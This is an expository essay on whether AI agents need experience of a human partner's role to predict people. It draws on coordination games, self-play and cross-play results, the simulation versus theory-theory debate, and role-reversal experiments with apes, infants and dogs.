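# Does an AI need experience of the human role to predict human partners?

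## What predicting a partner involves

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor that is just wide enough for both. They can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up face to face. Neither side is better in itself, so each person's best choice depends on which side the other is about to choose. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, use the term "mutual hesitation" for the failure in which pedestrians wrongly anticipate each other's passing side.

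People who work together constantly have to predict each other, such as who will reach for the pan, who will speak next, or who will call back when the line drops. A common explanation is that each can imagine the other's position or has held it, as when a waiter once worked in the kitchen. Delivery robots, driverless cars and software assistants now have to coordinate with human partners in the same way, but most have no experience of the human role, such as being a pedestrian or a cook. Whether an AI needs such experience to predict people and be predictable to them depends a good deal on what "predict", "experience" and "need" mean.

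### A partner who is also predicting

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), calls situations like the corridor coordination problems. The outcome depends on what everybody does, more than one combination of actions works, and so each person must choose according to what he or she expects of the others. With a score of 1 for a clean pass and 0 for a block, the corridor looks like this:

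| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Walker keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Walker keeps right | 0 | 1 |

If *p* is the walker's confidence that the partner will keep left, keeping left scores *p* on average and keeping right scores 1 − *p*, so the walker should keep left whenever *p* is above 0.5. Even slight information about the partner is therefore useful. With other payoffs, the same information may not be enough to justify matching the partner's more likely choice. Lewis gives a case in which coordinating on the first option scores 3, coordinating on the second scores 1, taking the second alone scores 0, and taking the first alone scores −26. The first option is worth taking only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) exceeds 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the confidence that the partner will take the first option. This requires *p* to be above 0.9. Somebody who is 80 per cent sure that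 the partner will take the first option should therefore take the second, even though the two will probably fail to coordinate.

Lewis suggests that we gain this confidence by "putting ourselves in the other fellow's shoes". A walker who knows what her partner believes and wants, and who assumes he is reasonably rational, can work through his reasoning to predict what he will do. Philosophers call this simulation, and contrast it with prediction from stored knowledge of how people behave. In the corridor, the reasoning is circular. She will keep left if she expects him to keep left, and she will expect that if she thinks he expects her to keep left, and so on, but every step supports keeping right equally well.

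In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives the example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. They have to "coordinate predictions" by finding something in the situation that both will notice and that each expects the other to notice. It isn't enough for the husband to ask "What would I do if I were she?", because she is asking the same thing about him. What stands out depends on who the people are. Schelling remarks that only someone versed in mathematics would think it natural to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular piece of ground. An AI could therefore reason faultlessly, share its partner's goal and still not know which side of the corridor to take, because it lacks the relevant fact about people.

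In most corridors people supply that fact by following a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's idea as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem that persists because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others conform. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow, some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the group settles on one. Lewis's full definition also requires that everybody expects everybody else to conform, and that all of this is common knowledge. AI researchers generally use the word in a weaker sense, for one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if all partners follow it. In this weaker sense, which is the one that matters for what follows, two machines can follow a convention even if neither has any expectation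 about the other.

### Agents that trained apart

An artificial agent moves down the corridor by following a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given what it has observed and done so far. "Keep left" is a policy, and so is "keep left unless somebody is already standing there".

A common way to produce a policy is self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself as partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the agent as controlling both players and improving their strategies together. Suppose training rewards the copies for passing each other cleanly. At first they move haphazardly. Eventually both happen to keep left slightly more often than right, so keeping left succeeds slightly more often, and training strengthens the tendency until they always keep left. In another training run, the same kind of accident leads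 them to keep right. Both runs finish with a perfect score, so the score doesn't show which side each run settled on.

The difference appears only in cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of two agents, A and B, as an average over the two ways of placing them:

cross-play score = ½ × (score with A in place 1 and B in place 2 + score with B in place 1 and A in place 2)

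The averaging matters when the places differ, as they do for a cook and a waiter. The two ends of a corridor are alike, so here the two terms are equal. If each training run settles on left or right with equal probability, agents from two separate runs choose the same side with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. They therefore pass each other half the time, although each always passes a copy of itself. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example, with robots that swerve to avoid a collision.

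One half is an average over pairs, and no single pair passes half the time. Two left-keepers always pass, but a left-keeper and a right-keeper block each other every time they meet, because "keep left" includes no response to failure. The average also depends on how many conventions there are and how evenly training runs are split among them. With ten equally likely conventions, it drops to one in ten. With two conventions, if 80 per cent of runs settle on left, it rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

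A self-play agent placed among people, 90 per cent of whom keep right, will successfully pass nine in ten of them if its training happened to settle on right, and one in ten if it settled on left. Its average success rate over training runs is again one half. The average would still be one half if everyone kept right, because the agent's training contained no trace of human habits.

Doing better than this is the problem of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without practice together. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the problem, asked what learning rule independent designers should agree on if their products will have to interact and the designers cannot settle the products' strategies beforehand. Their example was driverless cars from several firms. The strict version of the problem also rules out, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025)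 puts it, access to behavioural data and experience with specific groups of agents. (Hu and colleagues' own proposal, other-play, changes self-play so that arbitrary conventions stop paying.)

A human partner does not quite fit the strict version, which assumes that both sides have prepared for strangers in the same way. A pedestrian has not agreed to any learning rule and brings habits from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if a designer could accurately predict what people would do in any situation, coordinating with them would only require learning a best response, the policy that scores highest against those predicted actions. This is true if the person's behaviour is fixed, but in the corridor the person's choice depends partly on what he or she expects the machine to do.

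### Predicting, adapting and scoring well

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring from good teamwork that partners are predicting each other. Researchers rarely separate reacting to a partner's visible state from anticipating the partner's behaviour, so they readily take improved coordination as evidence that the agents model each other.

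Predicting a partner's next action means forecasting it before it begins. Identifying which side a person will pass on after they have already stepped that way is recognition, which is easier but may come too late. Even an accurate forecast is useless if it doesn't affect behavior. If a robot's vision software forecasts the correct side 95 times in 100 but its steering doesn't use the forecast, the robot will pass no more people than one without cameras.

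Adapting means changing one's own behaviour in response to what the partner has done. In *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, their account of how people keep time with an external rhythm, van der Steen and Keller (2013) separate adaptation, which is reactive error correction, from prediction. Error correction doesn't require prediction. A drummer who strikes 40 milliseconds late against a steady beat can halve the error at each stroke, to 20 milliseconds, then 10, then 5, by responding only to the last error.

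A walker can do something similar by waiting until the other person commits to a side and then taking the free one. This works very well as long as only one of them does it. If both wait, neither moves. If both step to the same side and then correct at the same instant, they block each other again on the other side, and this can keep repeating. A little randomness ends the cycle. If each blocked walker switches sides with probability ½, the chance that exactly one switches is also ½, so they get past each other after two tries on average. Treutlein and colleagues mention a procedure of this kind, due to Boutilier, in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they happen to coordinate, without predicting each other.

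This kind of adaptation is compatible with zero-shot coordination, because a fixed policy can include responses to what the partner does. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) states that agents may adapt to each other only within the episode they are playing.

The team's score is poor evidence of whether a robot can predict its partner. A robot that stops at the wall whenever it detects somebody coming will never block anyone, but it makes no forecasts. Suppose stopping scores 0.8, because it wastes a little time, while acting on a forecast scores 1 if the forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stopping is then better unless the forecast is right more than 80 per cent of the time. A robot that acts on forecasts that are right 70 per cent of the time would therefore earn its team a lower score than one that always stops, even though it does predict its partner.

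An AI's ability to predict people is also separate from its being predictable to them. A robot that always keeps right, in a building with signs saying so, is entirely predictable but predicts nobody. A robot that forecasts people's movements very well might use those forecasts to weave through a crowd along paths that no pedestrian could anticipate. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Klein, Woods and colleagues, includes mutual predictability among the conditions of effective coordination between people and machines. Here the term means that the AI and the person each forecast the other's actions measurably better than chance. This is a modest standard. Where nine people in ten keep right, a machine that always forecasts "right" is correct 90 per cent of the time without observing anyone. It has learned something true about the crowd,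 but it will be wrong every time about a person who always keeps left.

### What it means to occupy the human's role

The corridor example is poorly suited to questions about roles because both walkers have the same one. A small restaurant kitchen is a better example because one partner cooks while the other fetches plates and carries the food out. Each partner fills a task position, which is a place in a joint task with its own actions and information, whoever fills it. Role experience means having acted in the partner's task position, rather than having watched it or read about it. This definition still leaves three quite different senses in which an AI cook could be said to have occupied the plate-fetcher's role.

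On the most literal reading, an AI has experience of the human role if it has acted in the same task position. A self-play agent has plenty of this experience, since it controlled both players throughout its training. (Hayler and colleagues use "role" in this sense, to mean a player's index number.) By fetching plates, the agent can learn which actions are available in that position, how long a trip to the shelf takes and what goes wrong when the soup is late. But it learns about its own conduct in the position, which doesn't tell it which of several equally good habits someone else has. The corridor agents had walked from both ends throughout their training, and they still blocked half of the strangers they met.

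On a more demanding reading, the AI must have acted in the human role with human limits, knowledge and habits. An agent that fetched plates with a view of the whole room, a perfect memory for orders and no fatigue has held the role, but hardly as a person would. Designers can impose some of the limits by narrowing the agent's view, slowing its reactions and making it forget. The agent might then discover that someone facing the shelf cannot know that the soup is ready. Knowledge and habits are harder to impose. A human plate-fetcher may serve the oldest order first because a previous employer insisted on it, and an agent cannot learn that by carrying plates in a simulated kitchen. Someone has to build the habit in, or the agent has to learn it from people.

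The remaining sense involves no role experience. Designers train or adjust the AI on human data, which are records of what people did in the task position. Treutlein and colleagues say that training an agent as a best response to a model of human behaviour yields a policy for one particular problem, whereas they want general principles behind a human-like way of learning. Human data contain the habits that solitary practice cannot supply. But they include only situations that came up during recording, and they may not show why a person acted as they did. A record might show that the plate-fetcher stood still for ten seconds without showing whether she was waiting for the cook or had not noticed the soup.

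It seems quite possible that the answer differs between these senses and between tasks. In the corridor, an AI could learn which side to take from a tally kept at the door for an afternoon, but not from a million practice walks with its own copies. In the kitchen, if a pan catches fire and no record covers the case, it might help the AI more to have worked out, in the plate-fetcher's role, what someone there can see and reach.

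"Needed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that role experience is strictly necessary, so that no AI without it can predict people in the task. A single AI that predicts them without it would refute this claim. The weaker claim is that role experience takes the fewest resources to reach a given accuracy, and testing it requires comparing methods that use the same resources. The weaker claim could easily be true while the stronger is false. Simulated practice uses computing time and recordings use people's time, so the most efficient method may change from one year to the next, and from a kitchen to a hospital ward, even if what is strictly necessary stays the same.

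## Simulation and theory as accounts of prediction

Lewis's walker predicts her partner by working through his reasoning as if it were her own. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether, and how often, people really do this. From the 1960s, most philosophers and psychologists assumed that people predict each other with a theory, a body of general knowledge about what makes people act, which they apply unconsciously. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each argued that people can largely do without such a theory, because they can use their own minds as a model of other people's. Alvin Goldman took up the idea in 1989 and developed it at length in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The older view became known as the theory-theory, and its rival as simulation theory.

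*Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992) defends the theory-theory, but its analogy for the difference between theory and simulation is fair to both sides. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. According to simulation theory, the predictor's own mind is the model plane. Anyone who can read the textbook can use it, but a model has to resemble the thing it models, and an AI may not resemble a person very closely.

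### Two ways to predict a chess move

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), whose current version Gordon co-wrote, explains simulation with the example of a chess player who wants to know whether her opponent will take a pawn she has left undefended as bait. If he takes it, he will lose his queen a few moves later.

She starts with what he believes and wants. He sees the same board, wants to win, and wrongly believes he can take the pawn safely. She adopts those beliefs and goals in imagination, then chooses a move as she ordinarily would, and decides to take the pawn. Because she is only pretending, she doesn't act on the decision, and simulation theorists describe her decision process as running "off-line". Finally, she attributes the decision to him and expects him to take the pawn, without having relied on any general truth about how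 people choose.

Simulation theorists disagree about the last step. In Goldman's version, the chess player has to identify by introspection the kind of mental state the simulation has produced, and then judge that her opponent is in the same state. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, thinks this is needlessly elaborate. In his view, she starts by treating the facts as common to everybody and makes changes only where she has reason to. He gives the example of a treasure moved while its owner was away. A thief who saw the move would plan to go to the new location. To predict where the owner will go, the thief must disconnect the new location from her planning and put the old one back in. The chess player has to do the same with the fact that the pawn is bait.

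A theory-theorist derives the same prediction from a law. One candidate, the law of the practical syllogism, is that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about, he will, other things being equal, decide to perform that action. The opponent wants to win a pawn without loss and believes capturing this one will achieve that, so he will capture it. The player can use the law without being able to state it, just as she can speak her own language without being able to state its grammar.

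Theory-theorists differ about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children build it much as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about people and revising them when the evidence goes against them. Peter Carruthers and other nativists think much of it is innate and matures in a part of the mind specialised for the purpose.

Stich and Nichols use "theory" broadly, to mean any internally stored body of information about a subject, even if it is held in the connection strengths of a network and nobody could extract a rule from them. In their sense, a neural network that had learned from a million recorded chess games what players do in different positions would have a theory of chess players.

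Simulation theorists often argue that their account is simpler. The player already has a way of choosing moves, so she doesn't need to store a law that describes it as well. Gordon asks more generally why a system would need a theory of systems like itself. But Stich and Nichols point out that simulation would need extra machinery to disconnect the decision process from action, feed it pretended beliefs and read its output as a forecast about somebody else. The theory-theory needs less new machinery, because people must already have a way of applying stored knowledge to physical objects, and the same mechanism could probably handle knowledge about people. Stich and Nichols concluded that neither side could gain much by appealing to simplicity until there were working models to compare. Artificial agents that use their own policies to predict partners are now working models of simulation.

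### Resemblance and reuse

Mental simulation is surprisingly hard to define. Resemblance alone isn't enough, because it runs in both directions. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana, and somebody in another room pictures one. The picture seems to simulate Lisa's experience, but if resemblance were enough, her experience would also simulate the picture, which is absurd. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions by resembling the other. Mental images plausibly have the function of resembling what people see, so the picture can meet this condition. Lisa's experience doesn't, because resembling mental images isn't a function of seeing.

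Susan Hurley objected that this definition still fails to separate simulation from its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an imaginary character, Rosanna, who knows a great deal about vision and reasons extraordinarily well. She produces an image of a yellow banana from that knowledge alone. Her image may resemble Lisa's experience as closely as anybody's, but she produced it exactly as the theory-theory describes. Hurley concluded that simulation is reuse, so a person simulates seeing when the mechanism that normally lets them see produces the image. Rosanna has not reused her visual mechanism, so she isn't simulating.

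As Goldman replied, reuse isn't sufficient for simulation either. Somebody who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana is reusing the visual mechanism, but is hardly simulating Lisa. The encyclopedia adopts a definition that requires both resemblance and reuse. Heal prefers an account that doesn't depend on mechanisms. She imagines a mind with two separate decision mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and one for imagined ones, and suggests that the second could also simulate a decision. A programmer could easily build this arrangement by giving an agent a second copy of its policy and using the copy only for forecasts.

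Rosanna also presents a practical problem. Her answers may be just as good as a simulator's, so accurate predictions don't show which method produced them. The same difficulty arises in research on "inverse planning", which means inferring a person's probable goal from their actions. Gordon distinguishes two ways of doing this. An observer can try out candidate goals on her own planning system until one yields the observed action, or she can use a separate model of how people plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who developed the idea, present their account as the second kind but acknowledge that the first would fit their data equally well.

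### Does simulation need a theory after all?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is a kind of theorizing. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what she will do when the wind blows, her answer depends on her knowledge of physics. If she believes that no bridge can carry more than its own weight, she will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant, regardless of what a real bridge would do. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different.

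Heal and Goldman replied that people are very like each other, though not at all like bridges. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Goldman's two conditions for simulation without theory. The process driving the simulation must be the same as the process driving the target, or relevantly similar, and the two must start from the same or relevantly similar states. If both conditions hold, the processes will end in matching states, even if the simulator doesn't know how they work. Nobody can meet the first condition with a bridge. To predict her opponent, the chess player needs to choose moves roughly as he does and know what he believes about the pawn.

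Frank Jackson replied that the player must then be assuming that her opponent is like her, and that this assumption rests on a general principle, such as "human beings are psychologically similar". That principle is itself a small piece of theory. The usual answer is that a simulation can depend on a similarity without the simulator knowing about it.

The answer seems right about what a simulation needs to succeed, but it is less helpful to a predictor who has to decide when to trust one. A player who faces a six-year-old or a computer should not assume that her opponent chooses as she does, and she needs some information to know this. Stich and Nichols similarly concede that even the engineer with the wind tunnel needs a bit of theory, because she has to know which properties of the plane to copy.

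Davies sees a subtler way that simulation could collapse into theory, through unconscious knowledge. Suppose the player imagines "I believe that the pawn is free" and "I want to win a pawn", and some mechanism takes her from there to "I intend to capture it". A mechanism that reliably connects such thoughts about beliefs, desires and intentions could count as an unconscious psychological theory, if its causal structure matches the derivation of the conclusion from the theory's laws. Davies's solution is to have her imagine believing that the pawn is free. The content of her pretended belief is then a thought about chess, that the pawn is free. A mechanism that moves from thoughts about chess to a chess move doesn't embody a theory of psychology, so simulation remains distinct from theory.

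### Imagining a position and being in it

Heal accepts that simulation covers only transitions between mental states that make rational sense given what those states are about. If somebody wants sushi and believes that he can order it by calling Yama Sushi, anyone can imagine having the same desire and belief and work out that he will probably call. But if he has taken a drug that will make him sleepy, reasoning from his point of view won't reveal this, because the drug changes his state without giving him a reason for anything. Predicting its effect requires information about the drug.

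Another way to find out is to take the drug oneself. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) call this actual-situation simulation and distinguish it from imagining the other person's situation. The predictor puts himself in the other's circumstances, observes his own reaction, and expects the other to react the same way. To predict what Nichols will think 123, 456 and 789 add up to, Stich can add them himself, get 1,368, and expect Nichols to get the same answer. To predict how a distorted room will look to somebody through a viewing window, one can look through the window first.

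Stich and Nichols regard this strategy as uncontroversial because it requires no special ability to run a decision process on pretended beliefs. They also note that it is usually impractical. For example, a person would have to burn down her own house to predict how Martha will react to the news that hers has burned down.

Role experience is much more like taking the drug than like imagining the chess opponent's beliefs. An agent that fetches plates for an afternoon is in the fetcher's position and observes its own behavior. It can therefore overcome Heal's limit by discovering effects that nobody could have reasoned out in advance, such as how a long shift slows the fetcher's trips. But it can discover only effects that occur in itself. A person who takes the drug learns how it affects people, whereas a robot that carried plates all day would learn how the work affects its motors and battery.

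### What mistakes reveal

Since both accounts can explain correct predictions, incorrect ones are more informative. Simulation theorists emphasize egocentric errors, in which people predict that others will do what they themselves would do. The chess player knows that the pawn is bait. If she fails to keep that knowledge out of the simulation, she will decide to leave the pawn alone and wrongly expect her opponent to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a failure to "quarantine" one's own beliefs, a task that takes effort because those beliefs remain active while one is pretending. A well-documented example is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. Such mistakes are common, as we would expect if prediction worked by simulation.

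Young children's errors in predicting other people are compatible with both simulation theory and the theory-theory. In a classic experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, children watch a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in a box and go out to play. His mother then moves it to a cupboard. Asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, five-year-olds choose the box, but children of three to four choose the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Gordon takes this as a sign that the younger children cannot yet simulate somebody whose beliefs differ from their own. Stich and Nichols reply that a child who is acquiring a theory bit by bit might learn how beliefs and desires lead to action before learning how people form beliefs, and might assume in the meantime that everybody believes what is true. They also observe that the younger children don't project everything onto Maxi. The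 children predict that he will look for the chocolate because he wants it, although they have no plans to fetch it themselves.

The two accounts should differ on how well children report their own mental states. If simulation starts from one's own mental states, children should find those easier to report than other people's. Gopnik and Wellman found that children who fail the Maxi task also fail when asked about a false belief they themselves held earlier. The psychologist Paul Harris replied that remembering a past belief also requires simulation, because it means setting aside a present one. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not explain why the same children can, as Davies reports, correctly describe their own past desires and perceptions. It is not obvious why setting aside a present desire should be easier than setting aside a present belief. Davies judged the experimental side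 of the debate to be inconclusive.

Stich and Nichols base their own objection on a different kind of mistake. A model plane flies correctly in a wind tunnel even if the engineer has a false theory of lift. Similarly, a person who predicts by running her own decision process should not be misled by false beliefs about psychology, because the process doesn't use them. If such beliefs affect her predictions, she must be using a theory. Suppose shoppers tend to choose the rightmost of several identical shirts, although nearly everyone believes that position makes no difference. A simulator with the same tendency should predict the shoppers' choices correctly. If she expects them to choose each shirt equally often, she is apparently relying on the common belief about position.

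A simulation theorist could answer that the predictor had the wrong inputs. Imagining a row of shirts may leave out whatever draws people to the right in a real row, in which case the simulation doesn't start from a similar state. But one could give this answer for almost any failed prediction. Heal's restriction provides a more principled reply. A preference for the right-hand shirt is not a rational response to anything, so simulation was never supposed to cover it. However, we would then need theory to predict a lot of ordinary behaviour, since much of what a cook needs to know about a colleague consists of habits, slips and preferences of this kind.

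### Hybrid accounts

Most philosophers now think that people use both methods, although they disagree about which is central. Nichols and Stich later proposed an account in which people predict mainly from stored psychological knowledge and use simulation as a supplement. Goldman, Heal, Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft give simulation the larger role. Currie and Ravenscroft accept that some predictions need no simulation. If Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and he has just found one, we can deduce that he is happy. But people readily think of cases in which finding a dollar would upset Jimmy, and they may well find these exceptions by imagining themselves in his situation.

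Luca Barlassina's work on Huntington's disease, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people may use simulation to recognise disgust in faces but theory to recognise it from other visual cues. People with the disease have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces clearly and know what disgust is. This would make sense if people recognise the expression by partly reproducing the feeling. The same patients can still identify disgust from visual cues other than faces, presumably by using what they know.

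The encyclopedia concludes that a hybrid of simulation and theory will probably prove correct, but that the evidence doesn't yet establish what each method contributes. Goldman wrote that people "often" use simulation and declined to specify how often. This makes the hybrid view rather easy to accept, but of limited help for working out which method a particular prediction requires.

### A predictor that is not human

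These arguments are about human predictors, and extending them to an AI requires an inference. Goldman's two conditions for simulation are that the simulator and target decide in a similar way and that they begin from similar states. Role experience can help with the second condition. An AI cook that has fetched plates knows more about the fetcher's situation, so it can give its decision process better inputs. Role experience does much less for the first condition. If simulation works through similarity, the experience helps an AI only to the extent that the AI decides as people do. Where it decides differently, it needs a theory, in the broad sense that includes whatever a network has learned from human data.

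Suppose that an AI with complete knowledge of a person's situation would choose the same action as the person in 70 cases out of 100, so that simulation with perfect inputs is right 70 times. If the AI's actual inputs are poor and it is right only 50 times, better knowledge of the role could add the other 20. It can't be expected to add the remaining 30, because in those cases the AI would act differently from the person even if it understood the situation completely. Simulation then produces an egocentric error, and more practice in the role might only make the AI more confident of it.

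A strong chess program in the opponent's seat would recognize the bait and leave the pawn alone, so by simulation it would predict that he will do the same. Its designers could make it more like him by limiting how far ahead it looks. But to choose a limit of two moves rather than five, they would have to know how far ahead such players usually look. They would be using a theory of people to build a better simulator, much as the engineer uses some aerodynamics to build a model plane.

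Machines can also be more similar to each other than any two people are. A self-play agent in the corridor fully meets Goldman's conditions when its partner is a copy of itself, so it can predict that partner perfectly by running its own policy. The same method with the same inputs gives the wrong prediction every time if the partner is a person who keeps to the other side.

Simulation should work best where a position largely determines what anyone in it will do. Gordon suggests that people often bridge differences of role, such as diner and waiter or patient and doctor, by shifting to a generic point of view and assuming that anyone in that position will act in more or less the standard way. A waiter with a scalding plate will head for the nearest clear surface, and a robot that had carried hot plates with heat-sensitive grippers might well predict this. Gordon also expects that people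 will have to correct the shared starting point extensively when predicting someone from a very different culture. An AI may have to correct it even more, though perhaps less than its construction would suggest if it was trained on a great deal of human behaviour.

Neither account implies that role experience is necessary. The chess player can imagine the board from Black's side even if she has always played White, since simulation only requires her to use the right beliefs and goals as inputs to her own decision-making. Experience is one way of getting them right. Simulation theory does suggest that acting in a role should improve a predictor's forecasts more if the predictor makes decisions the way people do. If an agent that decides very differently from people gained just as much, that would be some evidence against the theory.

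Theory-theorists treat role experience as one source of evidence among several. It should help whenever it gives the predictor information it lacks, such as how long it takes to reach the shelf, and this should hold as much for an alien agent as for a human one. Other evidence should also be able to replace it. A cook who has only watched the plate-fetcher, but has learned from watching everything that fetching would have taught, should predict her as well as a cook who has fetched plates.

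## What playing one role teaches about the other

Experimenters can have partners swap roles to test whether, for example, a cook who has carried plates is any better at predicting the partner who fetches them. In the usual design, a subject learns one role in a two-part task and then has to perform the partner's role. Psychologists have tried this with chimpanzees, monkeys and children, and computer scientists have tried it with software agents.

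A subject who does well after the swap may be able to predict her partner because she has done his job. But she may also have learned her new job by watching somebody else do it in the first half of the experiment. Role experience explains her success only if she is drawing on what she did herself, and most of these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### Chimpanzees and monkeys that change places

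Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1992), in *Comprehension of role reversal in chimpanzees*, trained four chimpanzees to work with a human partner at an apparatus with four handles. One partner, the informant, could see which pair of trays held food but had no way to get it. The other, the operator, could pull a handle to bring a pair of trays within both partners' reach, but couldn't see which one to pull. Two of the chimpanzees started as informants and began to gesture towards the food without being trained to. The other two started as operators and learned to respond to the human's pointing. When all four were performing almost perfectly, the experimenters reversed the roles, and three of the four showed immediate evidence of understanding their new one.

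Povinelli and his colleagues tentatively took this as a sign of "cognitive empathy", the ability to adopt somebody else's viewpoint. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, objected that this interpretation needs two assumptions, neither of which the experiment supports. One is that learning the original role helped the chimpanzees with the new one. If it had, they should have learned each role faster when it came second than when it came first, but the results did not show that. The chimpanzees might have coped equally well with the new role if it had been their only one. They already had the skills for both roles, because they had all learned to pull the levers for food (the operator's job) in preliminary training, and they saw and used pointing (the informant's job) every day in the laboratory.

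The other assumption is that any benefit from playing the first role came from seeing the problem from the partner's side. Even if the chimpanzees did learn the second role faster, it might only be because they had become used to the apparatus or to working with a human for food. Heyes thought experimenters would need to vary the original task to find out which part of it helped, and doubted that any variation would give unambiguous evidence of empathy.

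Rhesus monkeys did not succeed immediately when experimenters switched them between similar roles. This could reflect a difference in empathy between apes and monkeys, or it could reflect a difference in habit. Heyes notes that rhesus monkeys don't normally point, so they lacked a habit that may have helped the chimpanzees. Hess and colleagues tested the habit explanation with Scarlet, a rhesus monkey who does point, and she did no better than the others. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although Scarlet was a single animal and may have pointed less than an average chimpanzee. She had also switched from informant to operator, so her new role required her to interpret pointing rather than produce it.

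If Heyes is wrong and the three chimpanzees did understand their new roles because of their old ones, then they understood roles they had never held in the experiment. That would suggest that one can learn a good deal about a role by playing the opposite one, and it would count against the claim that role experience is strictly necessary.

Experience of both roles also has limits. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* describes an experiment by Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues in which humans trained two chimpanzees in both roles of a task. One chimpanzee had to work out which tool would open a box of food and request it on a keyboard of symbols, and the other had to hand over that tool. When the experimenters paired them, the chimpanzees succeeded from the second day. Without the keyboard, they couldn't solve the problem, even though each had done the other's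 job. The experiment had no comparison pair in which each animal had learned only one role, so we don't know how much learning both roles contributed to their success.

### The goggles test

Heyes proposed a better way to test whether an animal uses its own experience to predict others. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through the red pair, for example, but not the blue pair. The colours are swapped for half of the animals. At this stage, none of them sees anyone else wearing goggles.

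The chimpanzee then learns a game with two human trainers. One trainer leaves the room while a third person hides food in one of four containers, behind a screen that blocks the chimpanzee's view. When the trainer returns, both trainers point to a container, and the chimpanzee gets the food if it chooses the one indicated by the trainer who stayed. Once it has learned this, the experimenters mix in occasional test trials in which both trainers stay but each puts on a pair of goggles. A chimpanzee that applies its own experience to the trainers should follow the one whose goggles it could see through.

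Two features of the design rule out easier solutions. The only visible difference between the trainers is the rim colour, which means nothing to an animal that hasn't worn the goggles. And the experimenters reward the chimpanzee on all the test trials or on none, so it can't learn the answer during the test. In an earlier experiment by Povinelli's group, one trainer wore a paper bag over his head while someone hid the food, and the chimpanzees seemed to prefer the trainer who could see. But they had started the test at chance, which suggests that they learned during it to avoid people with bags on their heads.

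The goggles test is close to what Stich and Nichols call actual-situation simulation, in which a predictor enters the other's circumstances and expects the other to be affected in the same way. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues review several later versions in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024). In one, Meltzoff and Brooks gave some 18-month-old infants an ordinary blindfold and others a trick blindfold that looked opaque but that the wearer could see through. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards a toy. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed the adult's "gaze" more than those who had worn the ordinary one.

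Senju and colleagues extended the method, according to *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*. Infants of the same age watched a puppet hide an object in a box. An actor then put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the object away. Infants who had worn an opaque blindfold expected the actor to behave as if the object were still in the box, but those who had worn the trick version did not. The infants had apparently used their own experience to work out what the actor could see, and so to predict what she would do.

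Results with apes are less uniform. Karg and colleagues gave chimpanzees experience of masks and box lids that were either opaque or see-through from a certain angle. The chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid that blocked the experimenter's view, but the type of mask she wore didn't affect whether they followed her gaze. Kano and colleagues showed apes a film in which a man stood behind a barrier while somebody moved an object. Some of the apes knew the barrier only as opaque, while others had found they could see through it from close up. The first group was more likely to look, in anticipation, to where the man would wrongly expect the object to be.

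Lonardo and colleagues tried two versions of the test with 92 pet dogs. The dogs had experience that would have helped them predict a person's behaviour, but they showed no sign of using it. In one version, 32 dogs explored two tunnels of different colours, one blocked by a transparent screen and the other by an opaque one. Afterwards the dogs stood where they couldn't see either screen, while the experimenter sat out of sight on the far side, making chopping sounds with a knife. 23 went first to the tunnel they could see through, so as a group they remembered which was which. But when the experimenter looked down a tunnel towards a bucket, the dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze when her view was clear than when it was blocked. In the other version, the dogs didn't prefer to steal a forbidden treat from the place she couldn't see.

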